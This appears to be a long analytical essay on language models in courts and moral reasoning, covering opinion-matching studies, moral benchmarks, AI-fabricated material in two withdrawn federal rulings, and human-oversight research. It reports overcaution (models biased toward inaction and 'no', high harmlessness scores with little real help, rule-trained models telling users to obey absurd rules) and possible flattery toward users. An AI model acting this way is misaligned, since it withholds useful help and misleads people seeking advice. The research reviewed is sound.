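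Patel and colleagues conclude that models track people's judgments fairly well overall, and that no typical answer was wildly different. The second conclusion is hard to accept for immigration detention, where the models' median was nine times as long as people's. The researchers also suggest that models may lean towards governments and companies, but warn that they didn't design the questions to test this.

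Some of the apparent lean may reflect existing law. American law already gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order. Several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, and the models almost always gave that answer. If the models' answers reflected existing rules, they addressed a different question from the one the public answered. Whatever the cause of the lean, the models' answers would mislead a court that wanted the public's view.

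The models' answers also varied much less than people's. At least half of the models' answers gave exactly $50 as a reasonable fee for a permit to demonstrate in a park, while half of people's answers were $75 or more away from the human median. Disagreement among reasonable people is often a reason to let a jury decide, so a judge who saw only the models' answers might conclude that a jury wasn't needed.

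The study's claim that models answer more like men, white people, older people and graduates needs testing in a larger survey. The differences are tiny. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers, models scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. The widest gap was between graduates, at 0.706, and others, at 0.687. The researchers tested these gaps on thousands of simulated sets of answers, all drawn from about 250 people. Running more simulations can make almost any gap statistically significant without adding information about the public.

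All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may answer differently. In Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), Buccafusco describes the study as the start of a project to track models over time.

### Where the judge's choices go

Even if a model reported public opinion accurately, someone would have to decide what to ask it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. The models gave similar answers, but these depended heavily on how the prompt framed the question. Both models also reversed their answers in every case when given standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could make.

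Newer models may change their answers less easily, but that wouldn't remove the problem of framing. Some judges think a constitution's words should keep the meaning they had for the public that adopted them. Others give more weight to later decisions or to present-day values. Anyone who asks a model for the original meaning has already chosen between these methods. Leaving the method out of the prompt doesn't avoid the choice, since the answer will then reflect whichever method the model's training made most likely. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment", meaning that a value judgment removed from one stage of interpretation reappears at another.

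Pruss and Allen think the appearance of objectivity makes this worse. Even if a model could match the public's views closely, they argue, judges would be presenting a choice of values as a finding of fact. Their best example, which doesn't involve a chatbot, is a 2022 case in which a federal judge in Florida struck down a rule requiring masks on public transport. The government had defended the rule as a "sanitation" measure. The judge found two senses of the word in dictionaries, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and thought that masks fitted only the latter. She then searched a large collection of texts and found that people used the word more often for cleaning. Other scholars did their own analysis and reached the opposite conclusion. Knowing which sense was more common also couldn't establish which one this law used.

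The best reply is that judges make the same choices with the tools they already have. As Newsom points out, a judge who consults several dictionaries rarely explains why she quoted one and not another, and a judge who relies on intuition leaves even less of a record. Newsom printed his questions and the models' answers in an appendix, so readers can criticise them. If the Florida ruling was wrong, it was because of how the judge used her evidence, and banning chatbots wouldn't have prevented the error.

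This answers the charge that models introduce discretion into a process that had none, but it doesn't show that they reduce discretion. A judge could try twelve wordings and publish only the one that gave the answer she wanted, and her appendix would look as transparent as Newsom's. Readers could check her result by querying the model themselves, but only while it still exists in the same form. Google had replaced Bard by the time Newsom's opinion appeared, but anyone can still consult the dictionaries he cited.

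### Asking a model before asking people

Models can help judges and lawyers notice meanings they have overlooked. In the speeding case, a model might list several readings of "emergency vehicles": vehicles with sirens, vehicles that an authority has approved, or any vehicle someone is using in an emergency. The judge can check each reading against the rest of the traffic code, so the list is useful even if the model can't predict which reading most people prefer. A driver without a lawyer could also use a model to see how her argument might sound to a stranger, provided she doesn't treat its response as a prediction of a jury's.

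Chen also suggests that if many models agree under many wordings, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, the meaning may be clear. That is reasonable for easy cases, but the models in the Duke study also agreed on $50 for a permit when people didn't agree at all. Disagreement among models may be more useful to a judge, since it takes little effort to find and gives a judge who feels certain about a word a reason to look again.

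None of this supports substituting a model's answer for a poll, and polls may be more practical than Newsom thought. The Duke researchers paid participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took under seven minutes. That comes to about $1.40 each, or $700 for 500 people and 25 questions, before the recruitment platform's fees. A survey for use in court would cost more, because experts would have to design it and the other side would challenge it.

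The two sides in the speeding case could agree on a neutral question, perhaps after using a model to find confusing wordings, and put it to 200 people. The result would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points from chance alone. If 190 said that a private car is never an emergency vehicle, the driver would have to rely on her defence of necessity. If they split evenly, the judge would know that ordinary meaning couldn't decide the case and that she needed another reason for her ruling.

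## Whether models can reason about right and wrong

A court can use a poll to learn what most people find reasonable, but a poll can't settle whether a driver ought to speed, because the majority could be wrong. Nobody has the authority to settle that question either. Researchers who test models on moral questions therefore have to choose what counts as success, and much of the disagreement about how well models do arises because they choose differently.

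### What to count as success

The simplest way to test a model's moral reasoning is to compare its verdicts with people's. *Discerning What Matters* likens this to testing mathematical ability by how well a system predicts people's answers. Many people think that multiplying a number always makes it bigger, so a system that predicted their answers perfectly would get 10 × 0.5 wrong. Likewise, a model that always matched the majority's moral verdicts would repeat the majority's mistakes. Verdicts also reveal little about the reasoning behind them. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing tests may not measure the abilities that real moral decisions require.

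Researchers can test a model's moral judgments without knowing the right answers by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and seeing whether the verdict changes. But a model that condemned every action would pass this test. Researchers also have to make a moral judgment themselves about which details shouldn't matter.

A rubric written by experts can give credit for reasoning as well as the verdict. However, an answer can mention every point in the rubric and still draw a foolish conclusion, and a good point that the experts overlooked receives no credit.

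### Early comparisons with people

The first studies mostly measured how closely models' answers agreed with people's. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), by Almeida and colleagues, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4's answers were the closest to people's, though agreement varied from one experiment to the next. Even where the answers correlated strongly, the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because the models' answers varied less.

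Low variation in a model's answers exaggerates an effect measured in standard deviations. Suppose people rate an accidental harm 4 out of 10 for blame and a deliberate one 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The effect is half a standard deviation. If a model gives the same average ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect is two standard deviations, or four times as large, even though the model's answers differ from people's only in how much they vary.

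*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found something similar with dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but tended to be more uncompromising. All these models are now obsolete, but the studies are still a useful warning that a high correlation with human answers can hide large differences.

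### The same question, asked differently

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, cast doubt on many of the early results. They found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A study that used only one set of labels might have measured a reaction to the labels and reported it as a moral preference.

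In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024) looked for systematic biases by giving 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people. When the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule, as in the other 13, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and more often than people did.

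A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". To separate them, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "no" sometimes meant acting, and gave them to the models and 474 new participants. Most models had both biases. Suppose the driver asks "Should I drive him to hospital now?" and, in another conversation, "Should I wait here for the ambulance?" A model biased towards "no" could answer "no" to both, although she has to do one or the other. The human participants did not have this bias towards "no". A third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from the online forum Reddit, gave the same result.

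The last study suggested that chatbot training caused the biases. A version of Llama 3.1 trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but a version that had only been pretrained did not. Maier told Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, that the biases came from adjusting the model to what its developer and users considered good chatbot behaviour. This is plausible, since a cautious "no" rarely offends anyone, but the comparison covers only one family of models. The models also date from 2024, so the size of the biases may have changed since.

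### Unpleasant stories and moral verdicts

Psychologists have reported that people help strangers more when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in models. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant, and placed them before unrelated moral questions. One text might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

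One set of questions offered two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. For cases where one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, the researchers calculated

p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break)),

where each p is the probability the model gives to that action. If a model gives 0.6 to helping and 0.2 to ignoring, with the rest going to invalid answers, it scores 0.75.

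After an unpleasant text, Llama 3.2 3B's score in clear-cut cases fell by more than 30% on average. This was the study's headline figure, but the model is very small, and its score also fell after pleasant and neutral texts. The texts averaged 941 characters, while the dilemmas had only a sentence of context, so such a small model may have lost track of the question. Comparing unpleasant texts with neutral ones isolates the effect of emotion better, and the largest average drop in that comparison was a little over 10%. Images had much smaller effects.

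GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, was much steadier. Its judgments of other people's behaviour didn't change significantly in either set of questions that asked for them. But it was still less likely to choose the rule-following action in clear cases after an unpleasant text. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and made two of the small models worse. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, the small model Qwen3-4B reasoned about what a person in a bad mood would probably do rather than what they ought to do.

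So the result is weak evidence about the best current models, but it identifies a risk worth testing for. People often ask for moral advice when they are upset and rarely describe their problem in one neutral sentence.

### Finding the relevant facts unaided

Adding an irrelevant story makes a question harder, and so does burying the relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* reports two experiments on the second problem. In the first, six models and a group of ordinary people answered 12 dilemmas from published collections. For each dilemma, they identified the facts that mattered, said how much each mattered and why, drew a conclusion, and listed what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant facts.

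For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed words that signal a moral issue, and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Professional philosophers also answered. This time three models were worse than the ordinary people at identifying the relevant facts, and the other three did about as well.

The researchers give each system a score, β, on a scale where ordinary people score zero. The chance that a rater prefers the system's answer to the ordinary person's is 1 / (1 + e^−β). GPT-4o had the highest score for identifying relevant facts in the first experiment, 0.33, so raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for the same task in the second experiment, −0.35, or about 41%. Both differences from ordinary people are modest, but the change from a positive score to a negative one is striking.

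The comparison also gave people an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each dilemma but used each model's first answer. Raters didn't prefer the philosophers' answers to those of ordinary people on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday problems, or the raters couldn't recognise a better analysis, in which case their low marks for the models are weaker evidence too. The new stories differed from the old dilemmas in several ways, so it is hard to tell whether buried facts caused the drop. Models may also have seen the published dilemmas in training.

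Still, the experiment tests something that matters in practice, because the chatbot will have to recognise for itself that the driver is choosing between a neighbour's life and children's safety. She might say that her neighbour has cut himself, it's ten past three and her usual route is closed, and leave the chatbot to work out that school is just finishing.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is the largest attempt to score moral reasoning with rubrics. Some of its 1,000 dilemmas are about everyday matters, such as whether to eat a bad meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Others are about decisions an AI system might have to make alone. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for scoring the reasoning, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point.

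A simplified rubric for the speeding case might give 3 points for considering the children near the school, 2 for asking how long an ambulance would take, 2 for recommending a definite course of action, and −3 for telling the driver to ignore all traffic laws. An answer that failed only to ask about the ambulance would satisfy criteria worth 8 of the 10 points, because avoiding the fault counts for 3.

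The researchers scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers, or a summary of it where the developer hid the full text. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% for identifying relevant considerations and 48% for weighing them logically. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical weighing, which doesn't match its figures for the individual models.) Avoiding harm may be easiest because an answer that recommends very little is unlikely to recommend anything illegal. Claude Opus 4.1 met 83% of the criteria for harmlessness but only 32% for helping someone navigate the dilemma. In its reasoning, it often planned a balanced analysis without working out what to do.

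Scores on this test were almost unrelated to scores on mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same company, apparently because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so mentioned more of the listed points. The scores are therefore hard to interpret as a measure of moral ability, since someone who saw at once that the children matter most, and said only that, would do badly.

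Most philosophers wouldn't do very well either. To check the rubrics, the researchers had experts write high-quality essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. The essays averaged 0.53 out of 1 when they argued for one conclusion and 0.55 when they argued for the other. Reassuringly, the rubrics didn't favour either side. But since good essays by experts scored so far below 1, a model's imperfect score doesn't show that it reasons badly.

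### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar think the low scores come mainly from the test's design. A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything that matters, while a model answering a question has no reason to mention all of it. They therefore had each model write rubrics, as the philosophers had, for 100 of the dilemmas. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged how much of the philosophers' rubrics they covered. The table compares this coverage with that of the same models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas.

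| Model | Coverage when writing a rubric | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The top three rows support Zhu and Lazar's argument that leaving a point out of an answer doesn't show that a model is unable to think of it. The other four rows are harder to interpret. They show old models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and two of these covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task, but the task may instead be too easy. A list of general considerations, such as everyone affected, the long-term consequences and the alternatives, would fit almost any dilemma, and a lenient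 judge might give it credit for many specific points. Swapping the rubrics between dilemmas could test this. If a rubric written for the bad meal also covered most of the points about scarce medicine, high coverage would be weak evidence of moral knowledge.

The rubric scores also depend on how reliable the judge is. *MOREBENCH* compared the marks given by its judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with those of human experts, and the judge scored 76 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. That may be enough to rank models that differ greatly, but the rubric scores of large and small models differ by only a few points.

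Zhu and Lazar also report that the models raised many points the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric (about five per rubric) and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' (about two). However, about 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the discussion, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points were unique, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points, at 4.4 to 1, compared with 2.9 to 1 for the next model. This may be because it wrote the best rubrics, but it may also have judged its own more generously.

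Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, whatever their argument. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, changing 44% of the criteria. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow, but making a criterion more general nearly always makes it easier to meet. "Considers that the children have no say in the risk" is harder to meet than "considers risks to other people", and the harder version may separate thoughtful answers from routine ones. After the changes, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored within a point of GPT-5.4. A panel of philosophers, rather than two models, should decide whether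 each change removed a fair or an unfair demand.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that appears in both this reply and the sceptical findings, wrote rubrics that covered 81% of the philosophers' points, but its choices in clear-cut cases got more than 30% worse when an irrelevant story came first. Listing what matters is evidently not enough to make a model decide well. Zhu and Lazar accept part of this, writing that rubrics can't yet test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis and that success on tidy dilemmas may not carry over to messier situations.

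### Good verdicts and moral competence

A model could give an acceptable answer because it responded to the right considerations or because it has seen many similar answers. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call this the facsimile problem. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that merely imitates good answers may fail when a case is unlike anything in its training.

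The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that to test models, researchers should write unfamiliar cases for which the obvious answer is wrong, and then vary them systematically. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, so adding the party should change a model's verdict, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. May and his co-authors add that moral norms differ between cultures, so a model used worldwide may need different tests in different places.

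May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. His main argument is that nobody has tests that could establish it. That is a good reason not to call a model a moral expert, but a weaker reason to conclude that it lacks competence, since the absence of tests can't establish that either.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small models as they processed questions about whether an action was acceptable. Some questions mentioned a social rule, and others mentioned the effects on the people involved. One pattern of activity tracked the kind of question, and a separate pattern tracked whether the right answer was to permit the action. Artificially strengthening the first pattern changed the models' judgments. But when Shi reworded the questions, that pattern identified the kind of question only 59% of the time,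 compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Shi concludes that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, but does not claim that they have adopted a moral theory.

Seth Lazar, who worked on both *Discerning What Matters* and the reply to *MOREBENCH*, is more optimistic than May. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he writes that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He separates recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his own work has mostly concerned the former. He also reports a failing in models trained to obey rules, which tend to insist that users obey them too, even when a rule is absurd or unjust. Such a model could list every reason for the driver to speed to the hospital and still tell her to keep to 30.

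### Telling a model which principle to apply

A court that used a model in a morally difficult case would want it to apply the law's values, regardless of the model's own tendencies. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested whether an instruction can achieve this. They gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas, most of them versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. They collected 65,575 answers across all versions of the experiment.

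Legal systems differ on whether the state may sacrifice a few people to save many. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground, because weighing lives against each other would violate human dignity. Some American cases leave more room for saving the greater number. The researchers therefore tested the models under four conditions. They gave the models no principle, told them that dignity is absolute, told them to balance dignity against the number of lives saved, or told them to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often the two newer models chose to sacrifice the few for the many.

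| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No principle | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and lives | 89% | 73% |
| Save the most lives | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 largely ignored the instruction about dignity, which said that nobody may be treated as a mere means. In one dilemma, a surgeon can save five patients by cutting up a healthy sixth for her organs. GPT-4 chose to do so every time, with or without this instruction. The later o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, followed the instruction and always refused. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, often declined to choose.

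Engel and colleagues criticise o3-mini for not responding to the instruction to balance. That seems a little harsh, because a person who weighed five lives against one might choose the five nearly every time. Without an agreed answer, no one can tell from a rate of 73% whether a model balanced the two principles or ignored one of them. GPT-4's failure is clearer, since an absolute ban on trading lives rules out killing the patient. Katz and Zamir's models followed an instruction to apply the law or to do justice almost too faithfully, but GPT-4's failure shows that this result doesn't hold for every model and every principle. A court would have to test each instruction on the model it planned to use.

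When given no principle to follow, the models sacrificed the few in 64% of cases on average, and people did so in 52%. Engel and colleagues conclude that the models have a utilitarian bias, meaning that they give too much weight to the number of lives saved. Part of the human figure comes from an online game whose players may not have taken their choices very seriously. More importantly, Cheung and colleagues found the opposite bias, with models favouring action less than people did. The difference may come from the dilemmas, since most of Engel's were far-fetched and Cheung's were realistic. Or it may come from the questions, since a bias towards answering "no" can't show up when the options are to intervene or not. Either way, models in general can't be described simply as utilitarian or as biased against acting.

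### Advice that people trust

People often rate models' moral advice highly. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Maier told Dolan that people had rated models' advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. May mentions people who preferred an AI's reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

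Such ratings are evidence that the advice is clear and sounds considerate, and perhaps that it is good. They can't reveal the biases that Cheung and colleagues found, because each person sees only one answer. A driver who asks whether to leave now and gets a thoughtful "no" can't know that the model would also have answered "no" to the opposite question. Maier therefore thinks developers need to test models for inconsistency, as psychologists test people, rather than rely on users' ratings.

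Relying on ratings could also encourage flattery. People usually describe a quarrel from their own side and may prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained to produce answers users like could learn to take the user's side. Models can differ widely when judging Reddit posts in which people describe their own conflicts and ask who was at fault. According to MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an early Claude Haiku model cleared the writer in 87% of cases, while Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79%. Claude may have been flattering the writers, or most of them may have behaved well, but the two models judged the same posts and can't both have been right. The pooled verdicts of several models came close to the human consensus, so asking more than one model may be a useful precaution.

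Cheung and colleagues measured the models' advice but not how far its biases sway people's judgments, which Maier calls an open question. High ratings make some influence likely, as does the earlier finding that people accept an answer more readily when it comes with an explanation. A bias has a much larger effect if people take the advice on trust, which philosophers debate as "moral testimony", than if they treat it as one opinion among several. To measure this effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people to get advice for an action, advice against it, or no advice, and compare their judgments. For flattery, they would also need to test whether people became less willing to apologise or to hear the other side.

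### Noticing, weighing and deciding

The evidence is strongest that models can notice morally relevant considerations. Leading models asked what matters in a clearly described dilemma give most of the considerations that philosophers list and add some worthwhile points. They may do less well when the relevant facts are scattered among the other details of an ordinary story, but the best evidence for that comes from models released by early 2025, and half of those did as well as ordinary people.

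Much less is known about how well models weigh conflicting considerations. A rubric can reward an answer for discussing a conflict, but not for getting the balance right, because the experts don't agree on the right balance. The nearest thing to a clear failure is GPT-4's choice to sacrifice the healthy patient after being told that it must not trade lives. A later model got that case right.

The clearest documented failures occur when models decide cases. Their verdicts can change with the wording of the question, and a verdict that does so can't rest on the merits of the case. Most of these failures come from small or old models, and reasoning before answering seems to reduce them, so there is reason to expect better from current models. But a model that reasons well on average could still fail on the question a particular person asks.

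This is a reason for the driver to ask a chatbot what she might have overlooked rather than what to do. If she wants a verdict anyway, she should ask in separate conversations, once whether to go and once whether to wait. She should rely on neither answer if they contradict each other. Even if they agree, both could be wrong, so she would also need to look at the reasons.

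## Whether human checkers catch the errors

Reading a chatbot's reasons helps the driver only if she can tell good reasons from bad ones. Lawyers checking citations, judges reviewing a clerk's draft and officials signing fines also have to be able to spot mistakes. Researchers have begun to test how well people do this, and incidents at two American courts show what happens when nobody checks.

### Two withdrawn rulings

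In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued rulings that contained invented material and withdrew them after the parties complained. Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges what had happened. Their replies show where the checks failed, though each judge was reporting on his own office.

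Judge Neals's ruling of 30 June allowed a securities lawsuit against CorMedix to go ahead. The defendants' lawyers found errors in it, and Grassley (2025) listed them in his letter to Neals. The ruling contained two statements attributed to the defendants that weren't in the cited sources, quotations that don't appear in the court decisions it cited, and claims that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed.

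Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. The judge's policy prohibited this, but he had told his staff about the policy only in person. The intern didn't disclose using ChatGPT, so nobody had a particular reason to distrust the research. Drafts in Neals's office normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify. Someone placed this draft on the public record before that review. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the ruling the next day. He reached the same result in a new ruling in August.

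Wingate's order of 20 July paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled* reports that the order referred to allegations, parties and declarations that didn't exist. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Here too, an early draft went onto the record without the usual review, which Wingate (2025) calls "a lapse in human oversight". He replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

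Neither draft went through the standard review, so the two cases can't tell us whether a careful reviewer would have spotted the errors, but they do show that a review policy is no use if drafts can be published without review. Neither judge explains who put the draft on the record or whether he had read it himself, and the public would expect a judge's own reading more than any other check.

The usual citation check might not have been enough either. Software that compares a draft with a case database can catch a false quotation from a court decision, but it can't catch a party who isn't in the lawsuit or a statement falsely attributed to a company. Someone has to check those against the case documents. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts would help with false citations, but only the second clerk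 could catch an invented party. Neals has put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process.

*Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that judges who delegate much of their work to clerks will not add such checks. It advises losing parties to look for fabrications in the ruling themselves, because this is cheaper than an appeal. That is sensible advice for a company with lawyers, but a driver contesting her fine alone would struggle to follow it.

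### The case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that insisting on human review, the obvious response to such failures, can make matters worse. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could do what the policies required.

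Much of the contrary evidence concerns automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. Suppose a program recommends whether to uphold speeding fines. A clerk makes an error of omission if she never considers the defence of necessity because the program's output omitted it. She makes an error of commission if she follows the program's advice to uphold a fine even though the photograph in front of her shows a bleeding passenger. Green reports that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify automated advice.

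People also reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations, based on risk scores, to release defendants, which increased detention. Police in London instead trusted facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they really were. In general, people seem to have trouble telling which advice to trust. Green thinks this difficulty is partly inherent in the task, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

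Green also objects on political grounds that promising human oversight can make a flawed tool look safe enough to buy, and then shift the blame for its errors onto whoever operates it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider computed risk scores in sentencing, relying on their discretion to guard against errors. It upheld the sentence under review because the score had made no difference. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

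Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, include evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification for public review. He doesn't claim that oversight always fails, and in one American county, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

His argument about ability applies less to citations than to judgments of weight, such as whether a draft took the neighbour's bleeding seriously enough. The tools he discusses mostly make predictions, and a judge who doubts that a defendant will reoffend has no document to consult. Someone checking a quotation can look at its source, and confirming that a page contains the quotation is much easier than finding the right page. His argument about blame applies to both kinds of output. Neals and Wingate each attributed the AI use to a junior member of staff, although Wingate added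 that it was his own job to ensure the accuracy of the cases he cites.

### How judges use risk scores

A more recent review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), finds little sign that judges trust algorithms too much. It covers studies of risk scores, which predict from facts such as age and criminal record whether a defendant will miss court or offend again. Most of these scores are simple statistical formulas that have little in common with language models. The review found only one randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but the trial detected no difference in how often they and judges who didn't see it made errors about reoffending.

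The 70% figure is hard to interpret alone because it includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway. The lack of an overall effect could mean that judges mostly ignored the score, or that the score improved some decisions and worsened others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also mention a study in Virginia in which recommendations became less influential over time, the opposite of what growing dependence would have produced.

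In a study of 62 judges, a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a good predictor of misconduct. An average across all judges would hide this difference, so a court that wanted useful overrides would need to know which judges made them.

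This offers little reassurance about language models. A judge can set aside a number and decide as she always has, but a draft ruling supplies the facts, the authorities and the reasons, so a judge who rejects it has to put those together again.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of a language model in courts took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build a chatbot called JudgeGPT. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family and retrieves passages from about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes. Judges can open the passages from footnotes in its answers.

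The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts, all volunteers, into three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, with six 90-minute classes and repeated practice in checking answers against sources.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received only the general course.

Judges who had the tool and the specific training submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had the tool and the general course.

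At the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of a district's judges had received JudgeGPT and the specific training, districts resolved 6.3% more cases, or about 1,848 a year. Court records give totals by district, so the researchers estimated this by comparing how output changed in districts with more and fewer judges trained in spring 2024, rather than by comparing the three groups. This comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups because the number of trained judges in a district depended partly on how many had volunteered, though the districts looked similar before the training.

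The 6.3% gain is surprisingly large for the amount of use. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases. Judges with the specific training sent only about five prompts a week over the first forty weeks, while the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. The true effect could easily be smaller, though a few well-chosen prompts might save a lot of time, and trained judges might have helped their colleagues.

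The trial also didn't directly measure whether judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals, which fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases when the share of exposed judges in a district rose by 20 percentage points. That drop is less than 1% of the average appeal rate, and the result was not statistically significant after their strictest corrections. They couldn't yet measure how often higher courts reversed the decisions, because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

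Appeals are a weak measure of correctness because most people who lose don't appeal, even when the judge was wrong. If the tool caused ten extra wrong decisions per 1,000 and one in fifty of the people wronged appealed, the appeal rate would rise by only 0.2 per 1,000, about the size of the change the researchers had trouble confirming. Clearer rulings might also discourage appeals, whether or not the rulings are right.

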